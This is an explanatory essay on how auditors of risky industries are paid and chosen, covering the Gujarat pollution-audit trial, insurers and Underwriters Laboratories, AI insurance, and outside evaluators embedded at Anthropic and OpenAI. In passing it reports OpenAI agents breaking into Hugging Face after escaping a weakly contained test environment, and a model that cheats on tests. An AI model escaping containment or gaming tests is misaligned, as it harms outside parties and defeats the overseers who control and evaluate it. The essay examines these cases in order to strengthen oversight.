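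Reformers tried to change both how rating agencies charged and who chose them. A 2008 agreement between the agencies and Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, required banks to pay for an agency's initial review even if they then hired another agency. In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign agencies to new securities. Congress required further study instead, and issuers continued to choose their agencies.

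### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on a different arrangement comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure the pollution from its chimneys and drains and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

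The court had added safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to recertify every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports. These safeguards, much like those people now propose for AI auditors, didn't work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Several auditors with good reputations had cut back or given up auditing because they couldn't do honest work at a profit.

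Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested an alternative in 2009 and 2010 with the board's help. Their sample was 473 plants, mostly in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants, chosen at random, under the old system and put the other 233 under a new one that differed in four ways:

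- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' visits, usually within days. Auditors knew that this might happen but not when.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate third of auditors got 52,500 rupees, the middle third 40,000 and the rest 35,000.

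The researchers also had engineers take readings at plants under the old system, so they could check auditors' reports in both groups against actual pollution levels. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. The true share was 59%, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from the four economists' research network. Many of the false readings were just within the legal limit, at 75% to 100% of it.

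| Plants | Particulate readings just under the limit, as auditors reported them | The same, as independent engineers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system made auditors much more truthful. Across all pollutants, 29% of reports under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. J-PAL reports that auditors who worked under both systems at once were more accurate at plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors ending up in one group.

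About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. A second J-PAL summary, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, gives the reduction as 28%. Average particulates fell from over 250 parts per million to under 200, against a limit of 150. One measure of organic waste in water fell from about 300 milligrams per litre to about 150. The dirtiest plants improved the most. They also had the most to fear, because the board could shut a plant or cut off its water and power. Almost a tenth of plants had lost their utilities for some time in the year before the trial.

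Duflo and colleagues estimate that proper audits and repeat visits cost only about $580 more per plant per year. They tentatively value the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, based on charges that China and Colombia levy on polluters. But they couldn't precisely measure what plants spent to pollute less, so they don't claim to have shown an overall gain.

The trial doesn't show which of the four changes produced the result, because every plant under the new system got all of them. Random assignment meant that auditors couldn't lose a client by reporting bad news. The fixed fee was nearly twice the going rate, so auditors could afford to take all the samples. Repeat visits made lying risky, and the bonus rewarded accuracy. Any one of these changes might explain most of the result, or they might work only in combination. The bonus started a year after the rest, but comparing the two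 years wouldn't isolate its effect, because auditors may also have changed their behavior as they learned about the repeat visits. To separate the effects, the researchers would have needed several groups of plants, each with a different combination of changes.

A separate part of the experiment suggests that more checking isn't enough by itself. For a larger sample of plants, the researchers raised the number of official inspections from about 1.4 a year to 3.1. The board issued more than twice as many citations to these plants, but it didn't impose significantly more of the costly penalties. Pollution didn't fall significantly either, at least in the preliminary results.

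### Bias audits of hiring software in New York

New York City was one of the first governments to require independent audits of AI systems. Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or sorts job applicants. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software. The auditor cannot be someone who helped build or use the software or who has a financial stake in the employer or vendor, but the employer or vendor commissions the audit and may pay for it.

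The auditor only compares how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, women have an impact ratio of 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so no software can fail the audit. An employer that doesn't want to publish a low ratio can decide that the law doesn't cover its software. The law applies only to software that largely replaces human judgement or counts for more than anything else in the decision, and the employer is the first to judge whether its software meets that description.

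For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers in the law's first months. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, a situation they called "null compliance". An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that its software fell outside the law, or might have ignored the law.

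In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. The city department responsible for enforcement relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about software if they don't know it scored them, and three quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right department. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, but the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The department largely accepted the Comptroller's recommendations, which included looking for violations itself and using the city's own technical experts. The report didn't change the law, under which employers and vendors hire their own auditors.

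It is hard to tell from the published figures whether New York's auditors were honest. The law's more obvious failure was that it produced few audits that anyone could find. In Gujarat, most plants submitted audit reports, but many of the reports were false. About three in ten plants submitted no report in a given year, and they mostly went unpunished. A law that requires audits of AI developers should at least state which companies it covers, so that a missing report is plainly a violation. This is easier to do for a handful of large developers than for thousands of employers.

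### Six developers and a few auditors

Having few clients makes capture more likely. Suppose an auditor has several equally profitable developers as clients, and one threatens to leave unless it gets a favourable report. The auditor loses that client if it refuses, but loses all of them if it gives in and someone later exposes the report. With six clients, refusing is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above one in six. The threshold is one in two with two clients, and one in 15 with 15, the most that a team in Gujarat could take on. For the gravest AI risks the chance of exposure may be low, since a dangerous flaw could go years without causing an accident.

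Paying auditors from a central pool would remove the developer's threat to take its money elsewhere. But Gujarat also assigned auditors at random, which requires many auditors who can do the same job. More volunteered there than the researchers could use. In AI, Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that organisations testing the most advanced models for safety probably employed only a few hundred people. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, had 15 to 20. The organiser of a lottery would have to exclude auditors without the right expertise, since SecureBio, a specialist in biology, could not usefully test for deception. Excluding auditors with ties to the developer as well might leave only one or two.

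Some proposals for licensed AI verifiers rely on competition to improve the verifiers' methods, but Scholl also argues that a verifier has less reason to improve if it gets its clients by lottery. The organiser of a pool could instead give more work to the more accurate auditors, much as Gujarat paid them more, but it would have to know which ones were accurate. In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the same chimney a few days later. A second AI evaluator could catch invented or omitted results by rerunning the first one's tests on a saved copy of the model, but that wouldn't show whether they were the right tests or whether the model was safe.

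Repeat checks would also have to work differently for AI audits. If every plant under the new system received all three visits, a 20% sample came to about 140 repeat visits a year. With six AI developers audited once each, a 20% sample would be about one audit, and the other five would not be rechecked. Repeating a fifth of the work in every audit would make more sense, and might add about $200,000 to an audit costing $1 million.

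METR has disclosed that it is under pressure to stay on good terms with developers to keep its access, and a pool wouldn't remove that pressure. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They don't recommend a particular way of paying, because there is so little evidence, but they list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry levy and business customers as possible payers. Whoever pays could specify the auditor's access in the contract before the work begins, so that the developer can't reduce it after seeing the first findings.

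Gujarat's auditors reported to a board that could close a factory, but an auditor of AI models who finds a serious fault can usually tell only the developer and, if the contract allows, the public.

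## Insurers as the certifier's paymaster: from Underwriters Laboratories to AI policies

A developer that pays its own auditor can punish the auditor for reporting problems. An insurer has more reason to want to know about them, because it may have to pay for damage its policy covers if the auditor misses a fault. Insurers and reinsurers have paid for inspections or required them since the early days of steam power and electric light.

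### Fire insurers and electric light

At the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, miles of new electrical wiring ran close to flammable plaster and jute. Fire insurers considered refusing to cover the fair. They sent for William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and agreed to cover it partly because of his inspections. In 1894 fire insurers and some makers of electrical equipment backed him in founding a testing laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). *Engineering Progress* (2016), UL's authorised history, reports that Merrill's small team ran 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000, or $40 a test.

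If UL passed a faulty switch that burned down a building, the building's insurer paid for the damage. The insurers shared the cost of testing through a joint body, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, so no insurer had to pay for tests that its competitors could use for free.

UL also charged manufacturers, who could put its label on goods that passed. In a 1914 speech reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012), Merrill said that UL's inspectors visited about 1,000 factories and that manufacturers had used 40 million labels the year before. The insurers' direct support ended once manufacturers' fees covered UL's costs, in 1917 by UL's account or about a year earlier according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and only about half of the products passed.

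UL now charged the manufacturers whose products it certified, but insurers kept much of their influence. Prominent insurance underwriters sat on the councils that had to approve UL's findings, and a manager from the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938. In the early 1920s, an aircraft needed a UL certificate to get insurance. A manufacturer would have gained little from a more lenient laboratory's label if insurers ignored it.

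The first product Merrill tested, in March 1894, was an asbestos paper. He found that it absorbed water but would not burn. Later work by UL and other fire specialists helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools, but asbestos turned out to be deadly to people who inhaled it. Fire insurers would lose money if a building burned, but not if the people who built it fell ill decades later. An insurer has a reason to pay for accurate inspection only for the risks it covers.

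### Boiler owners and car insurers

In January 1865, a brewery's boiler exploded in Mannheim, killing one man and injuring four others. *150th anniversary of the foundation of TÜV* (2015) attributes the explosion to a shortage of water, too much pressure and poor maintenance. A year after the explosion, twenty boiler owners founded a society to inspect and insure boilers, according to Wikipedia's *Technischer Überwachungsverein*. They took the idea from England, where, as TÜV NORD's *A brief history of the steam engine* explains, factory owners had already founded the Manchester Steam Users Association. Boiler owners in other German cities copied them, and these associations grew into the testing companies now known as TÜV. The inspections prevented so many accidents that, from 1871, members no longer had to admit a state inspector.

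The owners paid the inspectors who examined their boilers, but they had good reason to want strict ones. An explosion destroyed the owner's boiler and stopped the business, and members who insured one another would also have shared the cost. Meile der Innovationen quotes the Mannheim inspector's reports, in which he wrote that some owners awaited him "like a sick person awaits a doctor".

The TÜV companies now certify many things whose failure mainly hurts people other than the customer. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of one of them, TÜV SÜD, inspected a mining company's dam and declared it stable. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The customer was again paying for its own inspection, but the people living below the dam had no say in choosing the inspector.

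Car insurance is a closer parallel to AI, because almost every American state requires car owners to insure themselves against claims by people they injure. Car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results. Weil (2026) notes in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car buyers gain little from that feature themselves, but their insurers pay when the car hits someone.

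### What an audit is worth to an insurer

Suppose companies selling AI agents want insurance against a loss of $10 million. A careful seller has a 1% chance of such a loss each year and a careless one 3%, so their expected annual claims are $100,000 and $300,000. If half the sellers are careful and insurers can't tell which, they have to charge everyone about $200,000 a year, plus their running costs.

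One insurer then starts auditing applicants at a cost of $20,000 each. Half are careless, so it spends $40,000 on audits for every careful seller it finds. With expected claims of $100,000, each careful seller costs it $140,000. If it charges careful sellers $180,000, it makes $40,000 on each, and they save $20,000. Its rivals are left with more of the careless sellers and must raise their prices.

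But a rival that learns which sellers passed can offer them the same cover for $130,000 and make $30,000 on each without auditing anyone. If the first insurer matches that price, it loses $10,000 on each seller, counting what it spent on audits. An insurer that expects this won't audit. The careful department store in the earlier example had the same problem with the discounter.

Insurers can avoid this by paying for the audits together, as fire insurers did with UL and car insurers do with their institute. Or each seller can buy its own audit and show the report to every insurer. A careful seller would pay $20,000 to cut its premium by close to $100,000. UL ended up with roughly this arrangement, and it works as long as insurers are strict about whose reports they accept. If they accept any report, sellers will look for a lenient auditor, as banks did with credit ratings.

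An audit can also prevent losses. If a careless seller uses the findings to cut its risk to 1%, expected claims fall by $200,000 a year, which would pay for a good deal of repair work.

### The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, offers a combined standard, audit and insurance package for AI agents. Its founders include Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, formerly METR's chief operating officer. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* puts the company's funding by September 2026 at about €47 million. Fortune (2025) reported that an Anthropic co-founder was among its first investors. AIUC also helps fund AVERI, Miles Brundage's nonprofit.

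The standard, AIUC-1, covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, outside auditors check the seller's controls, while AIUC repeatedly tests the agent, reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, which also certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, announced in February that it was the first authorised auditor (Schellman 2026). Auditors review the controls once a year and technical tests take place at least every three months, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a support service.

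ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to get the insurance. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says that ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures, including attempts to trick an agent with hidden instructions. The policy can pay out if, for example, an agent gives a customer wrong information. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reports that the audit results affect whether a company can get AIUC's insurance and at what price. AIUC says its policies cover losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Other certified companies include Intercom, which sells customer-service software, and UiPath, which sells tools for automating office work.

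Testing every three months suits AI much better than a certificate that lasts three years, but the arrangement also puts a lot of power in one company. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* notes that AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, while the sellers of AI agents choose their own auditor for the controls. According to AIUC's announcement about ElevenLabs, "leading insurers" offer the cover, so those insurers would presumably pay most of the claims and have a strong reason to check AIUC's work. Selling insurance gives AIUC a reason to test accurately only to the extent that its own income falls when claims rise, or that the insurers can take their business elsewhere.

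AIUC acknowledged some of this in its letter to the Financial Stability Board, where it disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance and warned that relying on a few assessors could produce "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss a weakness that many certified agents share, those agents could fail at once, and the insurers would face all the claims at the same time.

AIUC-1 is also a standard for agents in use, such as a bank's refund agent, and its requirements for the most serious risks are less demanding. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, a company must "implement or document" guardrails against catastrophic misuse, so a company that builds its agent on OpenAI's model could perhaps comply by describing OpenAI's guardrails.

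### What other insurers cover and exclude

Many companies already have some AI insurance without knowing it. If an ordinary liability policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay when an AI system causes harm. Insurers call this *silent* cover, and they have charged little or nothing for it. A July 2026 report by AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the insurance industry called such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. AIUC does sell such policies, but its estimate could still be right.

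Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that such exclusions are spreading. In November 2026, Cowbell, which insures small and medium-sized businesses, began selling a separate policy for harm caused by AI agents that isn't covered by standard cyber and general liability policies.

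Other insurers cover particular failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and Weil notes that some cyber insurers now cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London back a policy from the start-up Armilla that pays legal costs and compensation when a customer sues over a chatbot's mistake. The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* explains that the policy pays only if the chatbot performed far worse than expected. It might pay if a chatbot that Armilla expected to be right 95% of the time fell to 80%, but might not if the chatbot was right 80% of the time from the start. The insurer therefore has to find out how good the chatbot is before selling the policy, which gives it a reason to pay for testing.

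Exclusions can increase the demand for audits, because a company that loses its silent cover has to prove itself to a specialist insurer. They can also leave harm uninsured, because a small company may go without cover and be unable to afford compensation for the people its AI agent harms.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants the law to require developers of the most advanced AI to carry liability insurance. He proposes this as an alternative to *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to verify developers against a standard. Under the leading proposals, including the FRONTIER Act now before Congress, the developer would typically choose and pay its IVO. Weil expects IVOs to compete by being lenient, as credit rating agencies did. The government could withdraw a lenient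 IVO's licence, but it would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgements. He argues that a government with that expertise would have much less reason to use private verifiers.

An insurer has a reason to estimate a developer's risk accurately, because it pays more in claims if the estimate is too low and loses the customer if it is too high. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent evaluator that would answer to it instead of the developer. It would also have a reason to monitor the developer throughout the policy, and it could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem. The government would only have to set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Some IVO proposals would also protect certified developers from lawsuits, but Weil would leave developers fully liable.

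Weil thinks UL's history supports his argument, because UL earned its authority when it answered to insurers who paid for its mistakes. He thinks it has stayed honest since then because the people who buy electrical goods are mostly the ones who would be hurt by them. But victims of a cyberattack by an AI agent may never have bought anything from its developer. He seems right about this, and it is a good reason to make insurance compulsory. Compulsory insurance also deals with free riding among developers, since none could save money by leaving the audit to a competitor.

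But having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement. Before 2008, bond insurers such as Ambac promised to pay if certain mortgage securities failed, and they misjudged those securities too. Ambac filed for bankruptcy in 2010. Weil accepts that bearing risk isn't enough. He would also require insurers to hold enough capital for the losses they cover, and developers to bear part of each loss.

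### Prices without a record of losses

Weil argues that insurers can price the risk of an AI disaster, despite sceptics' objection that there is no record of past disasters to work from. An insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, not the exact probability of a disaster, and it can set that price high when evidence is thin. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a history of losses, and they began insuring commercial nuclear reactors in the 1950s, when that industry was new. For AI, they could look at the computing power used in training, safety test results, and how widely the developer offers the model. A developer that is hard to assess would pay more, but could lower its premium by giving the insurer more information.

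His nuclear example is weaker than it looks. In 1957, private insurers could offer only $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Insurers can evidently start covering a risk without data, but they may limit how much they stand to lose.

The lack of data also makes it harder for an insurer to discover that it has misjudged a risk. A car insurer with 100,000 customers soon notices if 3% of them make a claim each year when it expected 1%. If an insurer covers six AI developers, each with a 1% chance of a major loss per year, there is a 74% probability of no loss at all in five years. If the chance is 3%, the probability is still 40%. An insurer that charged much too little could easily go five years without a claim and conclude that its price was right, while a rival that charged the correct price lost all its customers. With so few losses,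 competition could therefore produce low prices rather than the accurate ones Weil expects. Smaller and more common losses, such as data leaks, would give insurers much better feedback.

### Policies that last a year

An insurer that sets a price for several years can't know what it will be covering, because AI changes within months. Weil answers that liability insurers already write most policies for one year and can adjust the price when a customer's business changes. An employer, for instance, pays for workers' compensation insurance based on its estimated wage bill and settles the difference at the end of the year. An AI policy would cover everything the developer does. Small updates wouldn't trigger a new assessment, but starting a large new training run, publishing a model's weights or finding that a model can do more than the tests had covered would.

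This answers the objection about price, provided that the developer must tell its insurer about such changes before making them. Another problem with a one-year policy is that harm can come after it expires. If a developer publishes a model's weights in March and a criminal uses them in an attack three years later, the insurer that approved the release may no longer be covering the developer and may owe nothing. That insurer would therefore have less reason to ask what people might do with the weights in future years. A law could fix this by requiring the original policy to cover later harm from that year's releases, but insurers would charge more for such long coverage.

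### Catastrophes no insurer could pay for

The hardest objection is that the worst disasters would cost more than any insurer has. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. AIUC's report puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at about $100 billion and the wider economic cost in the trillions.

Suppose a developer's model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. An insurer that has only $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. An audit that costs $1 million and halves the risk would prevent $5 million a year in expected damage but save the insurer only $50,000, so the insurer wouldn't pay for it.

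Weil agrees that premiums won't reflect such risks and that an insurer would judge them no better than a paid auditor would. He would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the extreme risks directly. This brings back part of the difficulty he finds in IVOs, because a government can't recognise a false assessment of a catastrophic risk without much of the expertise his plan was meant to let it do without.

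He also suggests ways to make more money available. All the leading developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, as owners of American nuclear reactors do after a serious accident. Each would then have a reason to care about its rivals' safety, and perhaps to help pay for their audits. The government could also share very large losses with insurers, as it does for terrorism. More victims would be compensated, but insurers could have less reason to prevent losses unless they still bore a large share of them.

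Under another proposal, when a developer narrowly avoids a catastrophe, courts could order it to pay for the smaller harm it did cause, plus punitive damages that reflect how much worse the outcome could have been. If a developer's carelessness had created a 1% chance of $100 billion in damage, the punitive damages might be $1 billion. The developer might be able to pay that, but it could never pay the full $100 billion. Such a case would require a plaintiff and good evidence of how close the disaster had come, and many near misses happen inside a company, where no outsider sees them.

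Weil's most practical reply is that the same precautions often prevent both small and large losses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because of weakened safeguards and a testing environment that failed to contain them. An insurer worried about an ordinary lawsuit would want OpenAI to fix both, and the same repairs would help against a far worse escape. This argument works well for security, containment and monitoring, but less well for dangers that rarely cause small losses. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might go for years without producing a claim, and an insurer guided by past claims would spend its money on preventing problems such as chatbots that invent refunds.

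## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Insurers guided by past claims have little reason to look for the most serious dangers of AI, so someone else has to pay evaluators to look for them. These evaluators now rely mostly on donations, free use of AI models and, in some cases, fees from the companies they examine. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began hosting some of them as *embedded evaluators*, who come from outside an AI company but work within it and have access to its internal systems.

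Embedding evaluators inside the companies could allow much deeper audits than SecureBio could do in its four days with Astra. It could also add to the pressure METR already feels to stay on good terms with the companies.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little by advising the European AI Office. It refuses payment from AI companies, so OpenAI paid nothing for METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack. It also cannot take donations from the companies' employees, but the companies give it free use of their models.

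Donors have become much more generous. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR estimated that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work. In the six months to 14 August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments. If the most thorough kind of AI audit costs $5 million a year, $71 million would pay for more than two years of such audits at all six companies that signed the White House accord. METR has other research to fund, and donors can stop giving, but money is probably no longer its main constraint.

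According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, and some decline. The payment never depends on the results. OpenAI did not name the assessors that accept. Apollo Research and Transluce could be taking cash, credits or neither, so readers of their reports should look for a disclosure.

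OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing, and both their work and the contract terms were confidential. Those terms might have prevented testers from telling readers how restrictive the contracts were, so OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing them.

Anthropic also has a paid evaluator. The company announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, in building capacity for such work, though much of it may go to hiring and training rather than to any one evaluation.

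Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluations, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Stanciuc adds that no Anthropic customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than Accenture.

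Accenture has revenue of about $70 billion a year, so even $200 million from Anthropic would be roughly 0.3% of it. A share this small could still influence a verdict, because the people who deal with a client may depend on it heavily even when their firm does not. Faculty's managers presumably care a good deal about a contract of this size, and Accenture's consultants want to keep selling services built on Claude. When Arthur Andersen failed in its audits of Enron, its fees from that client, $52 million in 2000, were also well under 1% of its worldwide revenue.

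### Donors with a stake in Anthropic

METR is less independent of AI companies if its donors own shares in them. METR lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funding source. Most of that fund's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. METR also thanks individuals from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares in 2024. METR's ban on gifts from AI companies' employees would not by itself exclude investors.

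A donor who owns Anthropic shares could lose more from a critical report than they had ever given to METR. Someone with $100 million in shares, for example, would lose $5 million if the report cut the share price by 5%. Bad news would be especially expensive now because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

This criticism seems weaker than the objection to fees. METR has many donors, so losing one would hurt it less than losing a client would hurt an auditor with six. People who give money to prevent AI disasters are also unlikely to punish METR for finding signs of one, even if they own shares. METR could answer the criticism better by publishing the size of its largest gifts and its main donors' holdings. It already promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest that it can't remove.

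Personal ties may be harder to deal with. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, based partly on METR's own disclosures. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have to step aside.

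A rule that strict might leave hardly anyone to do the work, because many of the few hundred people in the field have presumably studied, worked or lived with people at the companies. METR could still bar evaluators from assessing their own former housemates and partners, which would restrict it much less than a general ban.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for every leading AI company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei proposes that the evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, whatever its rivals did.

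According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day that his company would do likewise. A matching pledge from a rival matters because one drawback of admitting evaluators is being at a disadvantage to competitors that don't. If only Anthropic lets outsiders see and criticise its work, only its salespeople have to answer for the criticism.

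The White House accord followed on 29 September. It included more companies but committed them to less. A company could comply by giving an outside tester a few days with a finished model. It wouldn't have to let the tester into the building, show how it trained the model or let anyone speak to staff, most of which Amodei's proposal requires.

Negotiating the details was difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, citing Reuters, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. The same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, how a company trained a model may explain both why the model is good at programming and why it cheats on tests. On 14 October METR proposed that developers permit private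 interviews with staff, allow prompt publication, and disclose any limits on access. A day later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the company's arrangement with METR.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and internal tools much like those its own risk assessment teams use. Anthropic has told its staff they may share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on the risks of misaligned models. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

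The exception for architecture exists because evaluators may also work for rival companies. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the risk justifies it. The six evaluators also work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six learn. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the six from asking most of their colleagues to check their reasoning.

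Anthropic's worry about leaks is plausible, since an evaluator with staff working inside several AI companies would be an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR may publish its own assessments of risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories set in advance. METR may state publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

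Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. Accenture's work is at an early stage, and it has less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

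Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't remove its examiners, and the regulator can restrict the bank's business. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, and the most it can do about a bad finding is publish it.

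### What METR could publish in November

The first published test of these relationships came from a slightly earlier project. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how quickly Anthropic's research was speeding up. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

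METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and wouldn't have been surprised by a figure close to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. The underlying evidence is important because different reasonable choices in the analysis gave quite different answers.

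Most readers can't see that evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could worsen the risks by showing other developers how to go faster. He also stressed that the project was separate from the new embedded evaluators.

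If McCandlish is right about the danger, as he may well be, outsiders have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion. Worries about its donors and friendships then matter more, because outsiders can't repeat the analysis. This problem seems to come with deeper access. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February risk report, METR saw an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. The published review appears to contain no specific redactions made at Anthropic's request. By November, METR had seen far more but could show readers a smaller share of it.

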